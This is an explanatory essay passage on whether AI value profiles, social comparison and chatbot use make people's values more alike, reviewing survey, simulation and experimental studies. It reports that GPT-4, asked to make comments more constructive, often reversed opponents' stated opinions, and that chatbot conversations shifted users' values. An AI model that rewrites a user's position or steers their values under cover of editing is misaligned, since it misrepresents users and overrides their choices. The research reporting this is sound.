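| Stereotypes | −1.5, −1.25, −1 | 1, 1.25, 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 1.60 |

The stereotyped scores have nearly the same total variance as the true ones, so a researcher who checked only the variance would notice little wrong. But they put the most traditional person in the town at −1 instead of +1, and the least traditional villager at +1 instead of −1. A chatbot that used these profiles would treat both people as typical of groups they don't resemble.

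Han and colleagues found large errors of this kind in GPT-4o. They asked it to answer as people from different groups, and compared its value scores with those of 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. When answering as a man, GPT-4o scored 0.58 points higher on tradition than when answering as a woman, whereas women in the survey scored 0.11 points higher than men. The gap between left-wing and right-wing people on hedonism was 0.74 points for GPT-4o and 0.03 in the survey. GPT-4o also did not reproduce the steady rise with age in real people's scores for tradition, conformity and security.

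Newer models make similar errors when given only a person's demographic details. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the World Values Survey and an American survey. On the World Values Survey, the models' predictions were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a table of the most common answers among people with the same details. Political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent in the models' answers. In a simulation of a company choosing which group to target, the models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large.

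A model can predict too little variety within groups and too much difference between them. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, had six recent models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people from their circumstances and attitudes. Within income groups, the standard deviation of the predictions was 24 to 60 per cent smaller than that of the real answers. Each step up a ten-step income scale went with a rise of 0.22 points in the real answers, but 0.24 to 0.28 points in the predictions. Life satisfaction is not a value, so value profiles may not have the same errors.

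The most advanced models sometimes omit group differences rather than exaggerate them. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between groups and their national averages in opinion surveys. For 14 to 20 per cent of these differences, the models gave the group the national figure. Some of these matches may be due to rounding, because the models answered in whole percentages. When the models gave a group a different figure, it differed in the right direction 87 to 88 per cent of the time.

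### What better models could fix

Better models should misread people less often. Gemma 4 confuses tradition with conformity less often than most of the other models in the Russian study. Developers can also program software to ask about a value a person has not mentioned, or to leave it blank. Larger models are not enough by themselves, since Chen and colleagues found that the more capable models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

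More information about each person may help more than a larger model. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that the best system it tested could predict only about 40 per cent of individuals' survey answers from demographic details. Powdthavee cites evidence that richer personal information can restore much of the variation that models lose, and written value profiles usually carry more usable information than demographic details. But no model can reliably detect a value that a person has never expressed, so it is safer to ask people about such values directly, as the PVQ-RR does.

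Even a perfect guess at Marta's PVQ-RR answers would leave out whatever the nineteen values don't cover. She and the colleague who is attached to his old regiment would still have the same tradition score. Yun and colleagues accept that Schwartz's scheme has a Western academic structure and may miss values specific to other cultures. One of their participants used the Korean word *ye-ui* for the deference that makes her wear a "social mask" even with people close to her. The nearest values in the scheme may be face and conformity towards other people, but neither is clearly the same as *ye-ui*.

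The wording of the questions is also a problem. The same participant hesitated to say she wanted a "secure and stable" country because that might make her sound like a Republican. Even a more accurate model would record her hesitation as a lower score for security.

Ye and colleagues developed software that can look for any value someone names, including one outside Schwartz's scheme. But somebody has to think of the value first, and a rare one is easy to overlook. Marta could describe hers in her own words instead, but an employer or researcher would then have to decide how to compare her description with other people's scores.

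## What people do when shown how their values compare with others'

Marta would learn from an accurate profile that she values tradition far more than most people do. She might be proud of that, ignore it, or start to wonder whether she should value tradition less. Comparison will make the values people hold more alike only if many people react in the third way.

The psychologist Milton Rokeach came closest to testing this. Starting in 1966, his research group at Michigan State University asked people to rank their values, then showed them how others had ranked the same ones.

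### Rokeach's self-confrontation experiments

People who take Rokeach's questionnaire rank 18 life goals, including freedom, equality, family security and pleasure, by importance. *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974), a doctoral thesis from Rokeach's project, describes the main experiment.

Each student ranked the 18 values, guessed how fellow students had ranked them, and then saw a table of the actual average rankings, in which freedom came first and equality eleventh. The experimenter said this suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. Students then stated whether they supported the civil rights movement. In a second table, students on all sides ranked freedom very high, but opponents of civil rights ranked equality very low, while activists ranked it above freedom. The experimenter suggested that the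 opponents might want freedom only for themselves. Finally, students compared their own rankings with the tables and marked the rankings they were dissatisfied with. A control group only ranked the values.

Rokeach's group tested the students again after three weeks, after three to five months, and after 15 to 17 months. Unlike the control group, the students who had seen the tables generally ranked freedom and equality higher than before. At the two later tests, their racial attitudes had also moved further towards equality than the control group's. Over up to 21 months, they were also more likely to act on the value of equality, for example by joining the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation.

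Rokeach thought the students changed their rankings because they became dissatisfied with themselves, not because they were copying each other. In his theory, a student who sees herself as fair-minded notices that she has ranked equality near the bottom and moves it up. He contrasted his method with the usual one of showing people that others who matter to them hold different values.

### What the comparison contributed

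McLellan tested which pieces of information the procedure needed by giving 287 white students different versions of it and having them rank the values again four weeks later. The table shows the average ranks, adjusted for small initial differences, where 1 is the most important and 18 the least.

| What the students received | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Own ranking, other students' rankings and the experimenter's interpretation | 7.55 | 4.87 |
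| Other students' rankings and the interpretation | 8.60 | 4.33 |
| Own ranking and other students' rankings, with the two values pointed out | 9.17 | 5.52 |
| Own ranking and the interpretation | 9.14 | 5.95 |
| Own ranking and other students' averages, with nothing pointed out (control) | 9.42 | 5.75 |

The full procedure raised equality by nearly two places compared with the control group, and freedom by nearly one. Leaving out the students' own rankings changed the effect on freedom little but made the effect on equality uncertain. Without either the interpretation or the figures for other students, neither value ranked significantly higher than in the control group. McLellan thinks students doubt that a label like "equality" describes anything real about them until they recognise their classmates in the averages.

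The control group's experience was the closest to using an app that shows value profiles without comment. These students also saw the averages, but nobody interpreted the figures for them, and their average rankings of equality and freedom did not change significantly. This rules out a large shift in the same direction across the group. However, McLellan compared only the groups' averages, not the spread within them, so the students' rankings could still have become more alike.

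In the groups that did change, the students moved in the direction that the experimenter's interpretation favoured. They were not conforming to their classmates, because the averages they saw came from the participants' own first questionnaires, and copying those averages could not have raised the whole group's ranking of equality. The students may also have become more alike, because earlier experiments had found the largest changes among people who started by ranking these values low.

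McLellan also asked one group to write their own interpretations of the figures. Only 21 of the 62 students drew the contrast between one's own freedom and other people's. More than 70 per cent of the 17 who already ranked both values high drew it. The 16 who ranked both low had the most reason to feel criticised by the figures, but they were the least likely to draw the contrast, and only one did.

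### Doubts about the method

One objection is that the students had learned which answer the experimenter approved of and repeated it at the next test. *Attitude Change and Values*, Brown's 1972 master's thesis from the same department, describes the procedure as a persuasive message. McLellan replies that mere persuasion would not last. He cites an experiment by Waddell, who tried to make black students more militant by telling them that people who ranked "a world at peace" first cared more about peace than about the oppression of black people. The students' rankings changed at once, but the effect was gone three weeks later. McLellan concludes that a change in values lasts longer only when it fits how people already see themselves.

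That explanation is hard to test because, as McLellan accepts, none of these experiments measured how participants saw themselves. His own results fit it only partly. Students who were dissatisfied with their ranking of equality did change it more, by 4.3 places on average in the full procedure, compared with 1.6 among satisfied students. But the full procedure did not make significantly more students dissatisfied than the versions that failed. The students' behaviour in Rokeach's main experiment is better evidence of a real change, since joining an organisation takes more effort than moving a label up a list.

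It is also unclear how well a person's ranking of equality reflects her attitudes. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* reports that equality fell further than any other value in Americans' rankings over those years, even though opinion polls found that antiracist attitudes were spreading. This national decline ran opposite to any effect the exercise had on students in Michigan.

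Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube (1984), in *The great American values test*, tested the method outside the classroom. In 1979, television stations in one part of Washington State broadcast their half-hour programme, which told viewers how Americans ranked their values and encouraged them to think about equality, freedom and "a world of beauty". The researchers compared residents with those of a city where the programme did not air. People who watched without interruption ranked these three values higher afterwards, and gave more money to related causes when organisations wrote to ask for it. But viewers chose whether to watch, and those who watched the whole programme may have been more open to its message from the start.

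Later experiments confirm that researchers can change people's reported values. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 such experiments, which found small to medium effects. They also cite a 30-minute exercise whose effect was still detectable four weeks later. Participants, for example, thought up reasons for a named value or confronted a conflict between their values and their self-image. In each case the researcher had chosen the direction of the change. The VAPT participants who changed their view of themselves had read explanations as well as charts. These studies are direct evidence that a comparison can change values when accompanied by an argument, but they show little about comparison alone.

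### Moving towards the neighbours' average

Research on other behaviour has tested comparison with less commentary. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) studied electricity use in 290 households in San Marcos, California. They read the meters themselves and left messages on people's doors giving the household's daily use, the neighbourhood average and tips on saving energy. For half the households, chosen at random, they also drew a happy face if use was below average and a sad face if it was above. The table shows daily use in kilowatt-hours before the first message and in the week after it.

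| Message | Household's use at the start | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | Above average | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Average only | Below average | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Average and face | Above average | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Average and face | Below average | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Households that saw only the average moved towards it from both sides. The gap between heavy and light users shrank from 11.1 to 9.0 kilowatt-hours, or by 19 per cent. Among households that also saw a face, the gap shrank by the same 19 per cent, but nearly all of the change came from heavy users using less. The small rise among light users who got a happy face was not statistically significant. Approval seems to have affected the level the households converged towards more than how much they converged.

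Some or all of this convergence might have happened without the messages. A family that used a lot of electricity one fortnight might have had guests, and would probably have used less afterwards anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and the study had no untreated control group to show how large it was. *The power of regression to the mean* (2015) describes two similar experiments with control groups, one on how much fruit students ate and one on unhealthy snacks. In both, the students who were told the norm changed no more than the control group did. Yu and Chen (2015) warn in *The need to control for regression to the mean* that the same flaw affects well-known laboratory studies of conformity.

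Schultz and colleagues could answer that the happy faces were assigned at random, so regression to the mean should have raised use equally among light users with and without one. Use rose by 0.65 kilowatt-hours less among those with a face. But by a rough calculation from the published test results, this difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, too small to rule out chance.

Larger trials show more clearly that such messages can lower energy use. In a sequel of the same title, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) describe the company Opower, which sent households reports comparing their energy use with that of similar homes, along with a message of approval. In more than 100 programmes, many with randomly chosen control groups, average savings ranged from 2 to 5 per cent. After the reports stopped in one large trial, about half of the effect remained. These averages do not show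 whether households became more alike in their energy use.

In a laboratory experiment, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, for example about Swiss crime statistics, and paid them for accuracy. The students worked in groups of twelve and estimated each answer five times. Between rounds, some saw the group's average, some saw everybody's estimates, and some saw neither. When students could see the others' estimates, their own became more similar and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole did not become much more accurate.

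Both studies are only analogies for value profiles. A student who doesn't know how many assaults the Swiss police recorded has good reason to move towards other people's guesses, since they may know more than she does. Marta wouldn't learn anything comparable about tradition by finding out that her neighbours care less about it. She might still move towards their view to avoid standing out, but unlike the students, she wouldn't be paid for getting closer to a right answer. Electricity use is also easier to change than a value, because people can simply turn things off.

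### What repeated averaging would do

A small yearly movement towards the average could remove most of a population's diversity if it kept happening. Suppose that everybody sees the average score m for some value, and that each person moves a fraction a of the way towards it. Someone with score x then has the new score

x′ = x + a(m − x)

Her distance from the average is now (1 − a) times what it was, so each round multiplies the variance by (1 − a)². The average stays the same, so this is homogenisation with no common shift. If a is 0.1, each round leaves 81 per cent of the previous variance, so 35 per cent of the original variance remains after five rounds and 12 per cent after ten. In the toy population with tradition scores of −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, ten rounds would move the most traditional person's score from 2 to 0.7.

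The calculation assumes that people respond to the tenth comparison as strongly as to the first, but the households in San Marcos responded less strongly to a second message. They received it a week after the first, and Schultz and colleagues read the meters again three weeks later. Among households that saw only the average, the gap between heavy and light users was 19 per cent smaller than at the start after the first message and 17 per cent smaller after the second, though the later figure leaves out some households. If the gap had shrunk by the same fraction again, it would have been about 34 per cent smaller. People may respond once and then settle, but regression to the mean would also produce a single change of this kind.

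People may also drift back towards their original values. Marta's grandmother and her parish gave her reasons to value tradition, and she still has those reasons after seeing a chart. Suppose that after each move towards the average, everyone moves a fifth of the way back to where they started. If a is 0.1, variance then settles at about 51 per cent of its original level. That is still a large loss of diversity, but the population never becomes uniform.

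### Clusters and people who want to differ

People may pay attention only to those who already resemble them. In bounded confidence models, each person averages her position with the positions within a set distance of it and ignores the rest. Hegselmann and Krause (2002) studied one version in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence models, analysis, and simulation*.

Suppose six people have scores of −2, −1.5, −1, 1, 1.5 and 2, and each listens only to people within 1 point of their own score. The three on the left average their scores and settle at −1.5, and the three on the right settle at 1.5. The two groups are now 3 points apart, so they ignore each other from then on. Variance falls only from 2.42 to 2.25, but the effective number of types drops from six to two. If each person instead listens to anyone within 3 points, all six reach zero after two rounds. In this model, more tolerance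 of distant views leads to less diversity.

In a related model by Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), people meet in pairs and compromise only if their opinions are close enough. When opinions start out evenly distributed, the number of large clusters that form is roughly the length of the opinion scale divided by twice the largest gap across which people will compromise. On a ten-point scale, people who compromise with others within 1 point of them form about five clusters, and people who compromise with others within 2.5 points form about two.

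*The Dissemination of Culture* (1997), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, simulates people living on a grid. Each person has several features, such as religion or style of dress, and each feature can take one of several forms. The probability that two neighbours interact equals the share of features they have in common, so neighbours who share none never interact. When two neighbours do interact, one copies one of the features on which they differ from the other. Neighbours who agree on two features out of five, for example, have a 40 per cent chance of interacting, which rises to 60 per cent after one copies the other.

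Axelrod's simulations of 100 people on a grid ended with an average of 3.2 separate cultures when each person had five features with ten possible forms of each. With fifteen forms, 20 cultures survived. Adding features reduced the number of cultures, because neighbours were more likely to have something in common. With fifteen features and fifteen forms of each, the average was 1.2. By analogy, a nineteen-value profile might bring people together by revealing something they share, whereas a single label such as "conservative" would keep them apart.

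But the cultures that survive in Axelrod's model are fragile. In *Global culture*, Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues (2003) let simulated people occasionally change a feature at random. A low rate of these changes was enough to reconnect neighbours who had nothing in common, and the whole grid drifted towards one culture. These models show which assumptions lead to one group or several, but they are not evidence about what real people do.

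Some people respond to a comparison by becoming less like the others. Schultz and colleagues describe Costa and Kahn's reanalysis of the Opower data, which found that politically conservative households increased their electricity use after receiving the reports if they already used more than the norm, gave nothing to environmental groups and did not pay for renewable energy. Schultz and colleagues suspect that these households saw saving energy as the norm of a group they wanted to keep their distance from. Jonah Berger and Chip Heath found something similar with tastes. Students stopped wearing a charity wristband after students from a nearby dormitory with a bookish reputation started wearing it.

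An app that told Marta her tradition score was far above that of "people in your city" could therefore have opposite effects. She may become less traditional if she thinks of the city as her own community, but more traditional if she thinks of it as a place that looks down on churchgoers. If enough people on each side moved away from the other, the population would split into opposing camps.

### Voting advice applications

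Before elections, millions of people use voting advice applications to compare their opinions with those of parties. These applications ask users whether they agree with a few dozen political statements, then show how closely their answers match each party's. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat gives two points when the user and the party give the same answer, one when only one of them is neutral, and none when one agrees and the other disagrees. If a user and a party give the same answer to two statements, only one of them is neutral on a third, and they take opposite sides on a fourth, the user scores 5 points out of 8, or about 63 per cent.

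Munzert and Ramirez-Ruiz (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, combined 22 studies from nine countries. Users were more likely than other people to vote and to change their choice of party, and they knew somewhat more about the issues. The effects were much weaker in experiments that assigned people to use an application than in surveys that compared users with non-users, probably because people who look for one are already more interested in the election. The meta-analysis covers voting and knowledge, so it does not show whether users' opinions moved towards those of the party that matched them best.

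Matching of this kind can affect which opinions an election result reflects, even if it changes nobody's opinions. A voter who wants both strict immigration rules and high taxes on wealth may match every party badly, but the application will still put one at the top of her list. If she votes for it, the election result won't show her unusual combination of views. The advice also depends on which statements the designers choose. In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) found that different selections could produce very different advice for the same voters.

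### When comparison narrows, splits or leaves values alone

The effect of showing Marta her profile probably depends on what the app shows beside it. An average with no comment might have very little effect. McLellan's control group showed no common shift after seeing one, and the evidence that people move towards an average from both above and below comes mainly from a study without an untreated control group. If the app showed Marta only her closest matches, she would be in the situation that produces clusters in bounded-confidence models, though no known study has tested this with values.

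An app is most likely to narrow people's values if it gives everyone the same target and a reason to feel bad about missing it. Rokeach did something close to this with equality, and a single session changed some students' rankings for more than a year. But he needed a value that most of his students already believed they ought to hold. An employer who wanted staff to care more about novelty might find it harder to make Marta ashamed of loving tradition.

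A designer could also use approval to protect unusual values. In San Marcos, only households that used little electricity got the happy face, which may have kept them from raising their use to the average. An app could tell Marta that her score for tradition is rare and that there is nothing wrong with it, and tell her neighbour the same about his love of novelty. No known experiment has tried this with value profiles.

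## Whether using language models narrows the values people express or hold

Software can influence Marta's values without showing her anyone else's profile. She may ask a chatbot to improve a letter to the council about a parish procession, or to help her think about a job offer. If the chatbot's suggestions favour certain values and millions of people use it, their letters may express the same values. In time, they may come to hold those values too.

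The studies in this section tested general chatbots, which don't use models of individual people's values. They are direct evidence of how chatbots affect people's writing and priorities, but only an analogy for the effects of explicitly measuring and comparing people's values.

### The values in chatbots' answers

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied the values that the company's chatbot, Claude, expressed in real conversations. They took a sample from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 conversations in which the answers called for judgement rather than just facts. A Claude model then listed the values that each answer stated or implied. It found 3,307 different values, but five of them (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) made up nearly 24 per cent of all mentions.

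That figure is a share of all mentions of values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of conversations, professionalism in 22.9 per cent, and the other three in 14 to 17 per cent each. A hundred conversations contained about 95 mentions of these five values, out of about 400 mentions of any value, which gives 24 per cent. Calculated the same way, the five values that users expressed most often made up about 8 per cent of users' mentions. But Claude's values may not be three times as concentrated as people's, because the researchers counted values that Claude implied, whereas for users they counted only values stated outright, to protect privacy.

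The five values also describe how an assistant does its job. Bank clerks are professional and thorough with everyone, and few people would expect customers to adopt a clerk's priorities in the rest of their lives. Claude also adapted to its users. In about a fifth of the conversations where it supported a value that the user had expressed, it expressed the same value itself. An assistant that did this consistently would express different values to users who expressed different values.

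A chatbot's advice shows more clearly which values it favours when values conflict. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. Each had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, such as fulfilment for the city and stability for the town. The researchers grouped the 2,288 resulting values under four headings, which amount to growth, achievement, security and care for others. They then made GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one option in each dilemma.

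The researchers scored each heading by averaging its win rates against the other three. If growth won 70 per cent of its contests with care, 60 per cent with security and 50 per cent with achievement, it would score 60 per cent. Care for others came last with all three models. Growth scored significantly higher than care and security, and about the same as achievement.

These scores cannot show that chatbots undervalue care, because the analysis has no human choices to compare them with. If someone asks whether to leave a friend who exploits her, the best answer may put her own growth first. Chen and colleagues also assumed that each option served only one value, although staying in a small town might serve both stability and family.

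On Schwartz's questionnaires, however, models tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and to reject power and achievement, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). A model may therefore rate caring highly on a questionnaire but choose against it when it conflicts with somebody's career. This makes it hard to predict which values users would converge on, if they converged at all.

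### How much chatbots resemble each other

Chatbots share many leanings. If people instead used many chatbots with different values, each could influence its users without making the whole population more alike. The study by Zhang and colleagues that sorted survey respondents into five types also placed language models on a map of human value profiles. The models were close together at its edge, and the larger commercial ones were nearest to the optimistic and open-minded types. Smaller open models were more scattered. The map reduces ten dimensions to two, so its distances are approximate.

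Models from different countries also lean the same way. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared 20 models with American and Chinese participants on a questionnaire about morality and on the World Values Survey, and all 20 answered more like the Americans than the Chinese. On the World Values Survey, the difference came mainly from a few questions. For example, the models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and physical punishment as less justifiable.

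Models also repeat each other's arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the topics of 195 *New York Times* debates. Among the people's main arguments, 65.3 per cent were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. Of the models' main arguments, 77 per cent overlapped substantially with at least one human argument. In debates with two clear sides, 63.4 per cent of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1 per cent of people's. The models had no instructions to vary their answers. The study compared arguments rather than values, and people with the same values can argue for a policy in different ways.

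### How rewriting changes the values in a comment

A chatbot's leanings can enter public debate when people use it to rewrite their writing. Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025) studied this in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* with 465 participants from India and the United States. First, 234 of them read a hostile Reddit thread about either same-sex marriage or Islam and wrote a comment. GPT-4 then rewrote each comment in at most 100 words to make it "constructive", which the instructions defined as respectful, balanced and based on facts. The instructions also included the writer's country and opinion.

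Another 51 participants wrote two comments each and used GPT-4 themselves to rewrite them. They could choose instructions or write their own, and ask for new versions until they were satisfied. This brought the total to 336 pairs of original and rewritten comments. GPT-4 labelled the Schwartz values in each passage, and two of the researchers checked and corrected the labels.

Rewriting reduced references to all three conservation values. Security fell from 18.2 to 10.6 per cent of all references to values, tradition from 10.0 to 5.0 per cent and conformity from 6.3 to 2.4 per cent. Benevolence rose from 12.1 to 21.2 per cent and universalism from 29.6 to 42.7 per cent. If each of these five values counts as one type and all other values together count as a sixth, the effective number of types fell from 5.3 to 4.4.

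That fall shows the comments as a whole referred to a narrower mix of values. The figures for the thread on same-sex marriage show whether people with different opinions came to sound more alike, which the fall does not. Each figure in the table is a percentage of all references to values.

| Value | Opponents' originals | All originals | Opponents' comments, rewritten | All comments, rewritten |
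|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 29.9 | 15.1 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Conformity | 12.4 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Universalism | 16.9 | 31.0 | 44.5 | 43.4 |
| Benevolence | 8.0 | 8.2 | 22.7 | 19.5 |

In their original comments, opponents of same-sex marriage referred to tradition 14.8 percentage points more than the thread average. In the rewritten comments, the gap was 2.8 points. Their references to universalism went from 14.1 points below average to 1.1 points above. Only the gap for benevolence grew, and it stayed small. Rewriting made the values people expressed more alike, rather than shifting everyone's in the same way. The comments of people who supported same-sex marriage changed much less, and those of people with a favourable view of Islam did not change significantly.

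GPT-4 often changed the opinion along with the values. When the values in an opponent's comment changed, the comment became neutral or supportive in 91 per cent of cases. One Indian participant wrote that India should not legalise same-sex marriage because it would harm the country's heritage and culture. GPT-4 rewrote the comment to argue that legalisation would not necessarily affect either.

The instructions explain part of the effect, since asking for a respectful and balanced comment already favours tolerance and concern for others. A human editor might also have softened the comments, but the study did not include one. The researchers asked half of the first 234 writers to be constructive, but by their measures these writers' comments were no more constructive than the rest. The study therefore cannot show whether someone could make a comment more constructive and keep its values. However,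 an editor who turned an argument against a law into an argument for it would have done more than improve its tone.

The study also covers only one model, which companies have since replaced with better ones, and only two topics, on which many people regard the other side as bigoted. The writers had not changed their minds, so people who read the rewritten thread would underestimate how many of their neighbours disagreed with them, though a reader who thinks bigotry should disappear may still welcome the gentler comments.

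### Which readers felt represented

Shahid and colleagues then asked 180 new participants which comment in a pair was closer to their own values. They did not know which version came from GPT-4, and they saw only pairs whose original writer was from their country and shared their opinion on the topic.

Overall, readers in both countries chose the rewritten comment about 60 per cent of the time. Americans who supported same-sex marriage chose it 68.4 per cent of the time, and Americans with a favourable view of Islam chose it 75 per cent of the time. Americans who opposed same-sex marriage chose the original 56.9 per cent of the time, and those who opposed Islam chose the original 53 per cent of the time. Indian opponents of same-sex marriage chose the original 52.5 per cent of the time, while Indians who opposed Islam had no significant preference.

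The two sides clearly differed in these results, but opponents only weakly preferred the originals. In every group with published figures, opponents chose the rewritten version at least 43 per cent of the time, even though rewriting had often changed the comment's position. Some readers in the study said they chose comments for being better worded or more respectful, so some opponents may have accepted a change of values for the sake of better writing.

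This also matters for writers. If Marta's letter about the procession came back more polished but with less about tradition, she might send it anyway. Participants who used GPT-4 themselves could ask for another version, but the researchers did not ask writers whether the final text still expressed their values.

### From style to values

Language models can also change people's writing by offering suggestions as they type. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people in India and the United States to complete writing tasks that drew on their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved American participants more effort than Indian participants. They also made the Indian participants' writing more Western, both in what they wrote about and in how they wrote it. This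 is direct evidence that a shared writing tool can reduce cultural differences in text, but it does not show that the Indian participants' values changed.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) make a much wider claim in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. They argue that language models favour common patterns because they learn to predict likely text, and that the most common patterns come disproportionately from wealthy, English-speaking groups. In their account, people who write with a model adopt its patterns, and their perspectives and ways of reasoning also become more uniform because language carries both. The resulting text then spreads the same patterns further.

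The evidence for the first part of this argument is fairly broad. The review cites studies in which texts written by language models varied less in style and vocabulary, and college application essays by models resembled those of wealthy applicants. It also cites work that found style becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. Something other than chatbots might have contributed to those declines, but we would expect to see them if the argument is right.

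The inference from more similar writing styles to more similar values is weaker. Two neighbours can send the council equally formal letters, one in favour of a new mosque and one against it. People have long written business letters and legal documents in standard forms while disagreeing about what to ask for. A careful reader may be able to tell a writer's age, region or personality from her style, but removing those clues doesn't change her priorities.

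Writing could still affect people's values. Rahman and colleagues cite older research showing that people who adapt a message for an audience later remember and judge its subject in line with what they wrote. People also partly infer their own attitudes from what they do. If Marta regularly signed letters that described tradition as a minor concern, she might come to believe that it was a minor concern for her. The studies of rewritten comments and writing suggestions did not test this, but Rahman and colleagues' experiment measured both writing and values.

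### What happened to values after a conversation

The 200 American participants in that experiment each completed three rounds. In each round, they read a real dilemma, wrote advice for the person facing it, and answered a different third of the PVQ-RR. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where a partner was happy. In another, a young man wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, someone planned to leave home although his family relied on his money and care.

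Only the second round involved AI. In that round, 150 participants discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The chatbots had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The 50 people in the control group read an AI-generated summary of considerations already present in the dilemma.

The main outcome was personal focus, the average priority people gave to openness and self-enhancement minus the average they gave to conservation and self-transcendence. Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points after conversations with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. The standard deviation of people's starting scores was 0.84 points, so the effect sizes were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, which researchers usually call small to medium. Self-enhancement accounted for most of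 the rise.

By the third round, later in the same session, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was significant. But with only 50 people per group, the study could easily have missed a remaining shift of 0.2 points, about half the original size, by a rough calculation from the published results.

The cause of the shift is also uncertain. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, and all three dilemmas set personal goals against obligations to others. Thinking longer about somebody's career, even without a chatbot, might have led people to rate ambition more highly. Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not explain the shift, because those who rated their chatbot more favourably did not shift significantly more.

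In the study of rewritten comments, GPT-4 added benevolence and universalism, whereas the conversations raised self-enhancement, which conflicts with both. Chatbots may therefore not draw people towards the same values in every task. Someone who used them both to discuss her career and to write about politics might be pushed in opposite directions, and the effects could partly cancel out.

### Whether participants became more alike

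Rahman and colleagues measured spread as the average distance between each person's profile and the average profile of the rest of the group. Immediately after the conversations, spread had fallen by 0.07 to 0.28 points relative to the control group, but none of these falls was significant. The study could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.33 points, about a quarter of the initial spread of about 1.30 points, so it could have missed a smaller fall. The result therefore does not show that the conversations left diversity intact.

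In the third round, spread did fall relative to the control group, by 0.35 points in the ChatGPT group and 0.44 in the Gemini group. The fall of 0.22 in the Claude group was not significant. Across the three groups, the relative fall was 27 per cent of the starting spread. Part of this difference arose because the control group's profiles moved further apart, rather than because the chatbot groups' profiles moved closer together.

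Value diversity fell mainly because people became more alike in how strongly they favored some values over others, not in which values they put first. Suppose one person scores +1.0 for openness and −1.0 for conservation, while another scores +0.2 and −0.2. If the first person moves to +0.7 and −0.7 and the second to +0.4 and −0.4, they are closer together, although both still put openness first. That counts as a fall in value diversity, but it is a milder loss than if people with opposite priorities came to agree.

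Immediately after the conversations, people's rankings of their values had become slightly more varied. By the third round, a measure of how widely profiles were spread around Schwartz's circle had fallen by 5 degrees. The study could not reliably detect a fall smaller than 23 degrees, so moderate convergence is still possible. The experiment also does not show whether the fall in overall spread lasted beyond the session.

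In their advice, participants reused words and ideas from their own conversation more than from another person's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. This reuse did not explain whose values shifted, which is evidence against the simple explanation that borrowing language changes people's priorities.

The advice did not become detectably more alike either, although each chatbot gave similar replies to different people. The participants' own messages varied much more than the replies, and each person's advice drew on the parts of the conversation specific to them. This is evidence against the claim that similar replies must produce similar thinking. However, everyone in the control group with the same dilemma read the same AI text. If that text also made their advice more alike, the comparison would understate the chatbots' effect.

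### When a common push reduces diversity

A chatbot that pushes all its users equally far in one direction shifts the whole population equally only if everyone uses it. If only some people do, diversity can rise. Suppose two halves of a population start with the same average, and then everyone in one half moves 0.4 points towards personal focus. The variance across the whole population rises by 0.4² ÷ 4, or 0.04, which is about 6 per cent of the variance in personal focus at the start of the experiment.

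Diversity falls if the chatbot instead pulls people towards a particular position, so that those furthest away move most. The rewritten comments followed this pattern, because opponents' comments changed more than supporters'. Judging by their rankings, the change in priorities among people who talked to chatbots looked more like a push.

Even a strong effect matters little for held values if it fades before the next conversation. Let each conversation move a person by s points, and let r be the share of that shift that remains when the next one starts. After many conversations, the total shift immediately after each one approaches

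s ÷ (1 − r)

If s is 0.4 and nothing remains, the shift never exceeds 0.4 points. If a fifth remains, the shift approaches 0.5 points; if half remains, 0.8 points; and if nine tenths remains, 4 points, which is nearly the whole length of the six-point scale. People would probably stop responding long before the shift got that large, but the formula shows that how long an effect lasts can matter more than its initial size.

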